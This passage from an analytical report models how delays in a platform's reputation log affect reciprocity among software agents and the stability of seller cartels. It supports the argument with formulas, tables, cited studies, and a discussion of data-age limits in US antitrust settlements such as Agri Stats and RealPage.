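With a reporting lag, no donor knows about the refusals for the first k rounds. The defector therefore receives b in each of those rounds and (1 − q)b afterwards. Helping is at least as good if

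b − c ≥ (1 − δ^k)b + δ^k(1 − q)b,

which simplifies to

**qδ^k ≥ c/b.**

The table gives the longest response time that satisfies this condition. The lag K is one round shorter.

| b/c | q | Longest k at δ = 0.9 | Longest k at δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 15 | 160 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 8 | 91 |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 109 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 40 |
| 1.1 | 1 | none | 9 |
| 1.1 | 0.5 | none | none |

At δ = 0.99, halving either q or b/c shortens the tolerable delay by 69 rounds. If b/c is only 1.1 and donors know half of their partners' reputations, cooperation fails even with an immediate log, because q (0.5) is already below c/b (about 0.91).

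### Three assumptions behind the formula

The calculation assumes that a defector stays in bad standing forever, that it can't change its identity, and that nobody punishes the agents who refuse to help it.

Bad standing need not be permanent. If the log shows only each agent's latest visible action, an agent that refuses to give saves c immediately and, k rounds later, loses qb on average, which gives the same threshold. Shorter punishments also harm honest agents less. If bad standing were permanent and one gift in a hundred failed by accident, an honest agent would lose its good standing for good after about a hundred rounds.

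However, a bad label has to last until the agent helps someone. In *The Other Side of the Coin*, Glaubitz and Fu (2024) study a model in which each interaction updates either the donor's reputation, with probability q, or the recipient's. (Their q is the share of updates that concern donors, not the chance of knowing a reputation.) Under the norms they call forgiving, a bad agent becomes good again when a good agent refuses to help it. An agent that never helps is then in good standing 1 − q of the time, and cooperation requires b/c > 1/q. If half the updates concern recipients, help must be worth more than twice its cost. Under unforgiving norms, a ratio only slightly above 1 is enough, but accidents reduce cooperation more.

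Cheap new identities are a more serious problem. A defector that can take a new name whenever its refusals appear in the log receives b every round indefinitely. The platform could charge a fee for each identity, which an honest agent would pay once and a defector would pay again every k rounds, where k is the response time. The fee needed to deter defection rises with the lag. At δ = 0.99, it is at least 6.2 times the cost of one gift for a response time of 6 rounds, and 173 times for a response time of 100.

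The third assumption concerns the discriminators. Refusing to help a defector saves them c, but if the log records this refusal like any other, k rounds later they lose qb on average. The formula requires qδ^k·b to be at least c, since otherwise nobody would help. So a discriminator would usually do better by helping defectors too, and the threat that sustains cooperation would disappear. Bolton and colleagues make the same point about discriminating on the last action alone. To avoid the problem, readers of the log have to know whom an agent refused.

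### How many strangers can an agent cheat before the log catches up?

Because k is measured in rounds, not hours, the job platform's six-hour log gives k = 6 for an agent that makes one deal an hour and k = 300 for one that makes 50.

Whether this matters depends on what makes an agent stop dealing. If agents leave after a certain amount of time, and all of them permanently deal faster, the limit in hours stays the same, because a defector cheats more strangers before its refusals appear in the log but also loses more deals per hour afterwards. Software agents may instead exist to complete a certain number of deals. If an agent has a one-in-a-hundred chance of stopping after each deal, its δ per deal is 0.99, and with b/c = 5 and q = 1 the limit is 160 deals. At 50 deals an hour, a six-hour lag lasts 300 deals, so the agent will probably have stopped before anyone can read about its first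 refusal.

An agent can also deal at its usual rate while it is honest and speed up only when it cheats. Suppose b is 5, c is 1 and an honest agent exchanges help once an hour, with an hourly δ of 0.99. Its future is worth 4/0.01 = 400. It can't deal honestly much faster because returning help takes work, but accepting help without returning it takes hardly any. If it cheats 85 strangers in six hours, about one every four minutes, it collects about 415, which is more than the 400 it gives up by losing its reputation. The formula, applied to hourly deals, would have allowed a delay of 160 hours.

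A platform could prevent this without publishing faster, by limiting how many deals an agent can have waiting to be logged. In the example, a limit somewhat below 80 per six hours would be enough.

The Maghribi traders of the eleventh-century Mediterranean may have had an advantage in coping with delayed news. Bolton and colleagues recount Avner Greif's description of how these merchants wrote to each other about the agents who traded for them overseas, and agreed never to employ one who had cheated any of them. If a known cheat later traded as a merchant, agents could cheat him without harming their own reputations. Letters and goods both travelled no faster than ships, so a cheat probably had few further ventures before the news arrived.

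### News that travels through a network

Raub and Weesie (1990), in *Reputation and Efficiency in Social Interactions*, compared "atomized" interactions with a system in which everyone learns immediately how their partners treat third parties. Self-interested actors reach efficient outcomes more easily in the second system. Raub and Weesie also analysed an intermediate system, in which actors learn about their partners' other dealings after a time lag, and showed that the conditions for efficiency become stricter as the lag lengthens.

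An example combines the three cases. Suppose a seller serves ten regular buyers in rotation, one a day. Each pays 1.1 in advance for work that costs the seller 1, and the seller's daily δ is 0.99. The seller delivers if δ^k ≥ 1/1.1, which allows a response time of up to nine days. If buyers never talk, a cheated buyer can react only when its turn comes again ten days later, so the seller cheats. If they share a log that is up to eight days late, the seller delivers. A log more than eight days late is no better than none, because the first victim returns after ten days anyway. Returning customers therefore limit the harm a lag can do, but the strangers in the donation game don't have this protection.

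Flache (2020), in *Rational Exploitation of the Core by the Periphery?*, cites several later studies that extended Raub and Weesie's analysis and tested its argument about networks and cooperation. His own model has no lag, but monitoring is limited in a related way, because the core members of a group see each other's contributions and know about the rest only from a noisy total. If the noise is strong and the poorly observed members are few, everyone can be better off when the core tolerates their free-riding than when it punishes every poor result. Agents might similarly do better to accept losses from a few partners whose records arrive very late than to let suspicion of them disrupt everyone else's cooperation.

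Michihiro Kandori showed in 1992 that strangers can sometimes cooperate without any record. Under the "contagious" strategy that Bolton and colleagues describe, each player cooperates until it sees a defection and defects from then on, which alerts the players it meets. Suppose 1,024 agents pair off at random each round. The number who have seen a defection roughly doubles each round at first, and the share who have not is about (1 − 1/1,024)^(2^t) after t rounds, or 97% after five rounds, 37% after ten and 2% after twelve. The original defector gets almost ten rounds' worth of cooperation in total, about as much as with a log that is nine rounds late. In a population of a million, it gets about 20 rounds' worth.

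Contagion is therefore quite fast, but it punishes everyone. Bolton and colleagues call it very fragile because a single defection ends cooperation for good. *Giving Gossips Their Due* reports that Kandori also found a more robust method. If players voluntarily share a small amount of information, they can sustain any mutually acceptable outcome even when particular pairs never meet again.

*Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network* (Giardini and Vilone, 2016) simulates what happens when such sharing is slow compared with the pace of dealing. Agents contributed to group projects and chose some of their partners, using their own experience and what others had told them. The number of gossip phases in each sequence of play ranged from one to five. With one phase, cooperation died out in groups of every size. Cooperators needed at least five phases to outcompete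 defectors in groups of four, but only two in groups of 20, where each agent hears from more others. This supports measuring a delay against the number of dealings, although the extra phases gave agents more information as well as faster information.

When agents sometimes misheard good reports as bad, cooperation in groups of four survived error rates of up to almost one half. Mishearing bad reports as good did more harm, because it let defectors into new groups. A lag produces this more harmful mistake whenever an agent starts to defect, since its label remains good until the first refusal appears.

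### When some actions never reach the record

Evolutionary models of indirect reciprocity examine which strategies survive when successful ones spread, and they often leave out delay. In *Indirect reciprocity with trinary reputations* (2012), for example, all players learn a donor's new reputation instantly. A brief search found no evolutionary model with an explicit reporting lag, but it was too brief to rule one out. The nearest equivalents are models in which the record misses some actions.

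*Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) compares two such models. In one, the record captures each action only with some probability, and otherwise the agent's old label stays. This doesn't change the benefit-to-cost ratio that cooperation requires, because if the record captures one action in ten, a refusal is ten times less likely to produce a bad label, but the label lasts ten times as long.

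Kim and Murase warn that the two effects cancel only if players stay long enough. Adding a discount factor shows how long they must stay. If the record captures an action with probability r, a label is on average 1/r rounds old. A donor should then help if δ^a, averaged over the label's age a, is at least c/b. If the age is always k, this becomes the lag condition with q = 1. The table compares missed actions with a fixed delay at δ = 0.99.

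| Chance that the record captures an action | Average age of a label | Minimum b/c with missed actions | Minimum b/c with a fixed delay of that age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 round | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 10 rounds | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 0.01 | 100 rounds | 2.01 | 2.73 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 rounds | 11.1 | about 23,000 |

Late and incomplete records differ little in effect when labels are up to about ten rounds old. When labels are much older, a fixed delay is worse, because an incomplete record still includes some refusals immediately and a defector can't know which ones.

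The other model gives a stricter condition. A recipient's reputation is available with probability q, and otherwise everyone treats it as unknown. Full cooperation requires donors to help unknown recipients as well as good ones. A defector therefore receives help whenever its label is missing, and the condition is again qb > c. So an operator whose log has gaps should keep an agent's last known label instead of blanking it.

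Kim and Murase also consider costly punishment, in which a donor gives up α to reduce a bad recipient's payoff by β instead of merely withholding help. The condition becomes q(b + β) > max{c, α}. With α = 0.5c and β = 4c, the values in one of their figures, cooperation becomes possible at b/c = 1.1 and q = 0.5, where withholding help was never enough. With a lag added as before, the longest response time at δ = 0.99 is 93 rounds. But agents who had gone back to helping would still face punishment until their labels changed. Kim and Murase find that when labels are often wrong, costly punishment can leave everyone worse off than if nobody ever helped.

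### Old labels and justified refusals

If readers have to judge whether a refusal was justified, a lag affects them as well as the donors. *The Evolution of Reputation-Based Cooperation in Regular Networks* (Sasaki, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2017) compares four rules, or norms, for assigning labels. The table shows the new label a donor receives.

| Norm | Helped a good agent | Refused a good agent | Helped a bad agent | Refused a bad agent |
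|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |

Suppose every agent sees log entries six hours late. At 9 a.m. agent A refuses to help an honest partner. B happens to see this and refuses to help A at noon. C knows only what is in the log, where A is still good, and helps A at noon. Both noon entries appear at 6 p.m.

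If readers judge B and C by the label the log showed at noon, B appears to have refused a good agent and becomes bad under all four norms, although the system depends on such refusals. C becomes good. If all agents had relied on the log, B would have helped A too, and this conflict wouldn't have arisen. A label that is equally old for everyone delays punishment, but donors and judges still agree.

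Readers could instead judge actions in hindsight. With a fixed lag, every action from before noon is in the log by 6 p.m., so all readers can work out that A was already a defector at noon. Under stern judging, B is then in good standing but C is in bad standing, despite having acted in good faith. Under simple standing, both are in good standing. Simple standing is therefore the best suited of the four norms to a late log, provided that entries include the time of the action.

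Hindsight works less well if entries arrive after random, private lags. Readers who see B's refusal before A's will label B bad, much as the seller mistook a punishment for a new price cut, and their disagreement with other readers can spread.

How far a disagreement about reputation spreads depends on the norm. Suppose two readers disagree about whether A is good. Under stern judging, they will also disagree about anyone who helps or refuses A, since whether either action counts as good depends on A's reputation. Under simple standing, they disagree only about those who refuse A, and under shunning only about those who help. Image scoring ignores the recipient's reputation, so the disagreement doesn't spread, but justified refusals are treated the same as unjustified ones.

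Sasaki and colleagues simulated 400 agents arranged in a ring, each interacting only with its neighbours. In one version, a single observer judged each action and everyone adopted its verdict, mistakes included. In the other, each agent judged for itself and made its own mistakes. Both versions had a 1% error rate. With shared verdicts, stern judging and simple standing both produced full cooperation when benefits were large. With private verdicts, simple standing did nearly as well, but cooperation under stern judging fell to zero unless benefits were high and each agent had few neighbours. Under shunning, the highest cooperation rate fell from about 60% with shared verdicts to 20% with private ones.

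These disagreements came from mistakes, not from news of different ages. A late entry eventually corrects the disagreement its delay caused, but the effects may last longer if other agents have acted on the wrong label in the meantime. Kim and Murase cite an earlier, more general warning from Murase and Christian Hilbe that no norm that everyone follows can keep cooperation evolutionarily stable if agents' opinions become completely independent of one another.

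### Ratings that are better late

The lag condition assumes that entries are accurate, but customer ratings often aren't, and an honest seller sometimes gets a bad one. An earlier paper by Chrysanthos Dellarocas, *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard*, finds that these unfair ratings limit how efficient any market that relies on them can be.

Dellarocas (2006), in *How Often Should Reputation Mechanisms Update a Trader's Reputation Profile?*, shows that a trading site can achieve more cooperation and higher efficiency by publishing ratings less often, if ratings are noisy and honest sellers earn a high enough profit margin. He compares a site that publishes every rating immediately with one that updates a trader's profile only after a set number of transactions, using a summary of the ratings since the last update. Batching the ratings helps for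 the same statistical reason that it helps a patient cartel.

A seller's margin limits how much the seller can lose, and therefore how large a batch buyers can use. In the earlier cartel example, where sellers earned 2 per period, the largest usable batch at δ = 0.99 was three results. With the same signals and the same gain from cheating, it would be two for a seller with a margin of 1.2.

Dellarocas also gives formulas for the best interval between updates. This interval is longer than one transaction in several realistic settings, according to *Research by Chrysanthos Dellarocas*, a summary by his university's Smith School of Business.

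Dellarocas measures the interval between updates in each seller's own transactions instead of in hours. A seller that trades faster therefore reaches its next update sooner, and it can't cheat any more buyers between updates than a slow one can. If a platform publishes updates every Sunday, a faster agent can cheat more buyers before the next one.

### What people do with a short record

Bolton and colleagues tested how people use partial information about strangers. The 192 students in their experiment played 14 rounds and never met the same partner twice. In each round, one player could give the other $1.25 at a cost of $0.25 in some sessions and $0.75 in others, so c/b was 0.2 or 0.6. Some donors knew nothing about the recipient. Others knew whether the recipient had given at their last opportunity, and a third group also knew whether the recipient's partner in that round had previously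 given.

When giving was expensive, players gave more often with each extra piece of information. When it was cheap, knowing only the recipient's last action made no clear difference. Even with no information, players gave 75% of the time when giving was cheap and 19% when it was expensive, although Nowak and Sigmund's condition predicts no giving at q = 0. People may therefore still help each other sometimes, however long the lag, but software agents that care only about their own payoffs would not.

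The next table shows how often players helped different kinds of recipient, averaged over both costs.

| What the donor knew | Recipient had given | Recipient had refused |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's last action | 60% | 39% |
| Recipient's last action and its partner's previous action | 80% | 35% |

Players who could see the context rewarded generosity more, but they made little allowance for justified refusals. They helped 36% of recipients who had refused someone ungenerous and 33% of those who had refused someone generous, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The lag condition assumes that people or agents who refuse a defector keep their good reputation, but among these students they mostly didn't.

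Bolton and colleagues varied how much donors knew about the past, but donors who received any information always saw the recipient's most recent decision. A direct test of the lag condition would keep the same game and show donors an earlier decision instead.

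## Is there a delay that stops a cartel and spares reciprocity?

Sellers of identical goods keep to a cartel's price if δ^k ≥ 1 − 1/n, and donors keep helping strangers if qδ^k ≥ c/b. A delay that breaks the cartel and spares reciprocity must therefore push δ^k below 1 − 1/n but not below c/(qb). If both groups are equally patient, such a delay exists only when

**qb/c > n/(n − 1).**

The right-hand side is 2 for two sellers, 1.33 for four and 1.11 for ten. The discount factor has dropped out, so patience determines how long the delay must be but not whether one exists. (If agents act so rarely that no whole number of periods falls between the two limits, no delay works in practice.)

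Reciprocity often passes this test because a donor gains only modestly by refusing to help. With b = 5 and c = 1, refusing raises the donor's payoff from 4 to 5 per round until the refusal appears in the log. By contrast, a seller who undercuts a cartel doubles its profit if there are two sellers and multiplies it by ten if there are ten.

For the next table, I assume that interest and turnover together make agents discount the future at 10% a day. If interest is negligible, this means agents stay for ten days on average. I calculated the delays myself from the two conditions.

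| Arrangement | Required δ^k | Longest delay it survives |
|---|---|---|
| Cartel of two sellers | 0.50 | 6.9 days |
| Cartel of four sellers | 0.75 | 2.9 days |
| Cartel of ten sellers | 0.90 | 1.1 days |
| Reciprocity, b/c = 5, q = 1 | 0.20 | 16.1 days |
| Reciprocity, b/c = 5, q = 0.5 | 0.40 | 9.2 days |
| Reciprocity, b/c = 3, q = 0.5 | 0.67 | 4.1 days |
| Reciprocity, b/c = 1.1, q = 1 | 0.91 | 1.0 days |

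If help is worth five times its cost, a log that is a week late breaks up all three cartels, and reciprocity survives even if donors know only half of their partners' reputations. If help is worth only 1.1 times its cost, reciprocity fails at a shorter delay than a cartel of ten does. A delay could then stop the cartel and spare reciprocity only if the cartel had at least 12 members.

The result depends heavily on the goods being identical. In the logit market, where buyers have favourites, two sellers with the same daily discount rate can sustain the full monopoly price with a delay of up to 9.3 days. At 15.4 days, just short of the 16.1-day limit for reciprocity with b/c = 5, they still keep 81% of the extra profit from monopoly. Cutting their share to 22% would take a delay of about 31 days, which reciprocity survives only if help is worth about 22 times its cost. In such a market, a delay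 that reciprocity can survive may remove only a small part of the cartel's profit.

### When one group stays longer than the other

The two groups will seldom be equally patient. Suppose the sellers are established firms that discount the future at only 1% a day, while the strangers who rely on the log still discount it at 10%. Cartels can then survive delays ten times longer, up to 69 days with two sellers and 10.5 days with ten. With b/c = 5, reciprocity still fails after 16.1 days if donors know every reputation and after 9.2 days if they know half. A 12-day delay therefore stops the ten-seller cartel and spares reciprocity if donors know every reputation, but if they know half, any delay long enough to stop the cartel also ends reciprocity. In neither case does any delay stop a two-seller cartel and spare reciprocity.

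With n sellers, a delay can stop the cartel and spare reciprocity only if the strangers' discount rate, divided by the sellers', is below ln(qb/c)/ln(n/(n − 1)). For b/c = 5 and q = 1, this limit is 2.3 for two sellers, 5.6 for four and 15.3 for ten.

Software agents make the reversal plausible, because a firm may stay in a market for years while starting a new agent for each task. An operator could narrow the gap by attaching the record to the agent's owner. A new agent would then inherit its owner's reputation, and the owner's patience would matter instead of the agent's. Cartels can also be short-lived, for instance if their members quarrel, and a short-lived cartel tolerates less delay.

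The two games also affect each other when buyers rely on the honesty of the same sellers who might collude. Suppose a seller on the job platform can take payment in advance and deliver nothing, while an honest job costs it 6. At a price P, delivering honestly is worthwhile for the seller only if δ^k·P ≥ 6, so buyers can't trust a seller who charges less than 6/δ^k. At 10% a day, this minimum is 6.15 with the six-hour log and 8.10 with a log three days late. A three-day delay is just long enough to break up the four-seller cartel in the table, but if that cartel charged 10, breaking it up would save buyers less than half of the overcharge. Breaking up a two-seller cartel would require a delay of a week, which would raise the minimum to about 12. If buyers would pay no more than 10, trade that relied on the log would then stop.

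### If the sellers can do without the log

In the table, a cartel of ten can tolerate a delay of about 25 hours. A seller who normally gets one order an hour would suspect undercutting after about five hours without one, so such a cartel could survive even if the operator never published the log. Agents have no similar clue about a stranger, so a longer delay would bring honest dealing closer to its limit without stopping the cartel. The sellers' order books would be too slow to replace the log only if orders were much rarer, such as one a day for each seller.

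The operator can avoid much of this harm by delaying only part of each entry. Strangers need to know who failed to deliver, or who refused whom, and when, while sellers who police a cartel need prices and quantities. If the operator publishes the conduct fields immediately and delays the price fields, the response time for reciprocity stays at one period regardless of the price delay. This also removes the problem with the lowest trustworthy price, because buyers still learn promptly about a seller who takes the money without delivering.

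Sellers can still notice that they have stopped getting orders when prices are withheld, but that information is harder to use. If they see the price log late, they can still call off a price war that began with a false alarm, which is harder if they never see the prices. Permanent secrecy should therefore damage this kind of cartel more than delay would.

Conduct fields can still reveal sales. If the log lists every completed job, a seller whose entries jump from 10 to 40 a day has probably cut its price. To hide this, the operator could publish each failure separately but give successes only as rough totals. A newcomer would then be harder to distinguish from an agent with a long, clean record, so the platform would need something else, such as a fee for each identity, to stop cheats from starting again under new names.

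Another difficulty is that buyers need to see current offers to shop. If those offers are public, a rival can read them or pose as a buyer, so the age of the prices in the log hardly matters. Separating the fields should work best where buyers and sellers agree prices privately.

### If the record is noisy

An operator who responds to high cartel profits by slightly lengthening the delay may raise them further. In the earlier example, two patient sellers who saw only a noisy going rate earned 1 an hour when the log published the rate every hour and 1.66 when it published three hours of rates at once.

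An operator can avoid this by delaying only exact prices, since a delay doesn't make them better evidence for the sellers. The operator should publish a noisy market average promptly or not at all.

Customer ratings are noisy too, but Dellarocas found that honest sellers with high enough margins can gain from less frequent updates. An operator could therefore release quality ratings in batches while publishing the market average immediately. If it updates a seller's profile after every 20 jobs, however, rivals can infer from the timing how fast that seller is selling. Randomly varying the number of jobs between updates would make this inference less precise.

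### If prices are high without punishment

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso concluded that the pricing programs they audited kept prices high because they had never learned to undercut profitably. Neither threshold applies well to programs like these. Delaying the whole log could leave their prices unchanged, or even keep them high for longer, while harming reciprocity.

Conjeaud and colleagues suggest another remedy, adding random noise to the times when programs update their prices. This should do little harm to reciprocity if entries are dated, because donors don't need to act at the same moment. But random timing had little effect in their simulations when programs could see a rival's current price, so it may also require restrictions on price data.

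An operator who doesn't know why prices are high could test whether punishment sustains them by varying the delay of the price fields alone, which wouldn't put honest dealing at risk. If punishment does sustain the prices, a long enough delay should lower them, provided that the sellers have no faster source. If prices stay the same, either punishment isn't sustaining them, the delay is too short, or the sellers have a faster source. Prices could also rise, since the patient programs of Wang and Ye earned more when they knew less about demand.

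### Age limits in competition law

Competition authorities already use the age of data to judge what rivals may share. For many years, US authorities would generally not challenge an exchange of information that met the conditions of a "safety zone". According to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *DOJ Withdraws Policy Statements Including Guidance on Information Sharing Among Competitors*, a third party had to manage the exchange, and the data had to be more than three months old. Each statistic also had to combine figures from at least five participants, none with more than 25% of the weight, so that nobody could work out another participant's figures.

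The Justice Department withdrew the policy statements containing this safety zone on 3 February 2023. American Action Forum's *Justice Department Withdraws Health Care Antitrust Enforcement Policy Statements* quotes the department's view that the statements were "overly permissive" on subjects such as information sharing. Faegre Drinker's *DOJ Withdraws Health Care Antitrust Statements* links the decision to the growing use of algorithms and techniques that can identify participants in anonymised data. The department announced no replacement and has since taken a case-by-case approach.

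The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors also set no fixed age at which data become historic. Whether data are historic depends on the market, including how often its firms renegotiate prices.

American settlements with particular companies have again set fixed ages for shared data. Agri Stats collects data from competing meat processors and sends them reports. According to the government's court filing, as quoted in MLex's *US DOJ submits competitive impact statement for Agri Stats settlement* (2026), processors could use the reports to "effectively monitor output decisions by their competitors" and coordinate a reduction in output. The theory of collusion describes this use of a shared record.

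The settlement proposed in May 2026, as summarised in the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), would ban the sharing of non-public prices among processors and of most figures for individual plants or companies. Other information would have to be at least 45 days old on average, and most of it would have to be on sale to the public. Mondaq's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* adds that data reflecting a decision about how much to produce could be shared only if the decision was made at least 90 days earlier. This separate minimum matters because a 45-day average alone would allow a report covering the last three months up to yesterday.

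RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The government accused it of using landlords' confidential data to set rents for their competitors, and the two sides agreed to settle in November 2025. Under the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), RealPage may use other landlords' non-public data to build or adjust its models only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from a lease still in force. When the software recommends a rent for a particular property, it generally may not use such data, however old they are.

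According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the limit is 12 months because that is the most common lease length and only about 7% of leases are longer. Database copies at least 16 months old count as free of active leases, because virtually all their leases have ended by then. The department therefore based the limit on how long rents stay in force, not on how long a cartel could wait to punish a cheat.

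The settlement is now in effect as a court judgment. A federal judge in North Carolina approved it, as Dixon (2026) reported on 19 May in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. The judgment lasts seven years, although the government may end it after four. RealPage didn't have to admit wrongdoing, and the state's own case continues, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. In separate litigation by renters, a federal court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, as Strupp (2026) reported on 3 November in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*.

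To show the effect of postponing punishment, the next table gives the largest cartel that could still hold the monopoly price if its members saw nothing newer than the stated age. The figures were calculated for this report and assume identical goods, 5% interest a year and no other reason for impatience.

| Rule | Minimum age of data | Largest cartel that could still collude |
|---|---|---|
| Agri Stats, general rule | 45 days on average (treated here as exactly 45) | 162 sellers |
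| Former US safety zone | 3 months | 80 sellers |
| Agri Stats, production decisions | 90 days | 81 sellers |
| RealPage, training data | 12 months | 20 sellers |

None of these limits would stop a small group of long-lived firms from punishing a cheat in time. Several cartels fined by the European Commission compared sales only every three or six months. In a market where agents leave at 10% a day, even a 45-day delay would stop both collusion on identical goods and reciprocity at b/c = 5, so a single legal age for records can't suit both kinds of market.

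An age limit can also make data less useful for working out what rivals are doing now. Suppose 90% of the gap between a landlord's occupancy and its usual level persists from one month to the next. On average, 85% of a gap remains after 45 days, 73% after three months and 28% after a year. How often prices change matters a great deal for limiting what firms can infer about rivals, which supports the Commission's approach, but much less for preventing punishment, where the limit depends mainly on how long firms expect to stay in the market.

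The requirements about aggregation may do more to prevent collusion than those about age. A statistic that combines five firms' figures can show that somebody sold too much without showing who did. Delay alone can't conceal which firm it was, so a three-month-old report that names every firm could be more useful to a patient cartel than a total published promptly.

### Programs trained on old data and run on current prices

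A pricing program learns from its training data how demand and rivals respond, and uses its runtime data to track what is happening now. It could learn from year-old records that landlords in a town match one another's rent cuts within a week, then apply that lesson to a cut it sees this morning. The response time k depends on how quickly the program sees the cut, however old its training data are.

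The former safety zone offered little protection against this. A vendor could in principle have trained a program on aggregated figures just over three months old and run it on current advertised prices without failing any of the zone's conditions. The Agri Stats limits are more likely to lengthen the response time, because they apply to the reports that processors receive. A program that reads those reports gets no newer figures than a person would, but it can combine them with newer information from elsewhere. For example, Agri Stats' subsidiary may keep selling its price reports, which the Justice Department describes as less detailed and available to all interested parties.

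In the RealPage judgment, the runtime ban delays a response more than the 12-month limit does. But the software can still use public data, which include advertised rents, publicly offered discounts, vacancies, and information given to anyone who reasonably presents themselves as a prospective renter. If a landlord openly cuts its advertised rent, a competitor's program can therefore respond almost at once.

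A landlord might instead discount privately, leaving its advertised rent unchanged but giving new tenants a free month. Before the settlement, RealPage's software drew on landlords' records of actual rents, which it updated nightly according to the American Antitrust Institute (2026). Without those records, rivals would have to detect the discount by noticing that they were losing tenants. That could be slow, because if leases last a year and end evenly across the calendar, only about a twelfth of a building's units come up for renewal each month. So the runtime ban could lengthen k considerably for hidden discounts while barely changing it for open ones.

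The American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for stronger competition enforcement, doubts that the runtime ban is as strict as it looks. A landlord may collect its competitors' current figures itself and enter them into the software, and the ban relies on a definition of other landlords' data that excludes such "owner inputted" data. The institute asks how much of this information RealPage may use. It also claims that RealPage may train models on it, but the judgment forbids that. The Justice Department says runtime recommendations will use only public data and the landlord's own non-public data, but the judgment's definitions are less clear.

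The institute also points out that the judgment could be read as protecting only the data of landlords who don't use RealPage, which would let the software keep using current data from all its customers. The institute thinks other parts of the text support the stricter reading, as does the department's explanation. Even so, whether the response time is a day or several months could depend on a definition. The department considered eight public comments on the settlement and continued to support it, according to the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2026).

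Shared pricing rules are harder to control by limiting data. In the institute's example, RealPage recommends a 20% increase to every landlord in a town. Each landlord expects that the others got similar advice, so it feels safe raising its own rent by 10%. Nobody has used confidential data, old or new. The judgment partly addresses this danger. Landlords must set their own limits on automatic price changes, and RealPage may not reward them for accepting its recommendations or use the same artificial demand curve for competing properties in one metropolitan area. But competitors can still get their advice from the same trained models.

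A common model could also remove an obstacle to learned collusion. The programs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained separately lost most of their high prices when paired with new partners. Landlords who buy advice from one vendor face less of this problem because the vendor can design the advice for all of them.

The 12-month limit can keep recent confidential facts out of the model itself. The judgment combines it with a geographical limit. RealPage's three existing models may distinguish between states but not between towns, and any future model trained on other landlords' non-public data must not distinguish between places within the country at all. Together, these limits make it very hard for a model to store the recent state of a local market and pass it on as a recommendation. If a new building has less than two years of its own records, RealPage may use another owner's data,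 but only from a different metropolitan area, which gives some of the protection that the age of the data can't.

The American Antitrust Institute argues that RealPage could fill the gaps left by the data limits by combining year-old confidential data with recent local data from public sources. It also sees a drawback if the limits do work. Some evidence links pricing software to faster rent cuts when demand is weak, and a model trained on old, statewide data may be slower to detect a local downturn.

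Other settlements in the same case restrict the use of non-public data regardless of its age. Cortland, a landlord that settled in January 2025, may not use any third party's non-public data to train or run its own pricing software, according to the Justice Department (2025). The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge, a property manager, contains a similar ban. But it also lets Willow Bridge use software that complies with the RealPage judgment, so the company could still get advice from models trained on competitors' year-old data.

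Age limits also don't control which facts an intermediary passes on. In Wang and Ye's simulations, an intermediary always told two sellers when demand was strong, but sometimes reported weak demand as strong too. In theory, this makes a report of strong demand unreliable enough that sellers are less tempted to undercut each other. When the sellers were learning programs, the intermediary could produce a range of profits by varying how often it told the truth. At every discount factor tested, that range included all the profit levels achieved under full disclosure. All of the intermediary's reports were current, so a vendor barred from doing this with fresh confidential data might still try it with public data.
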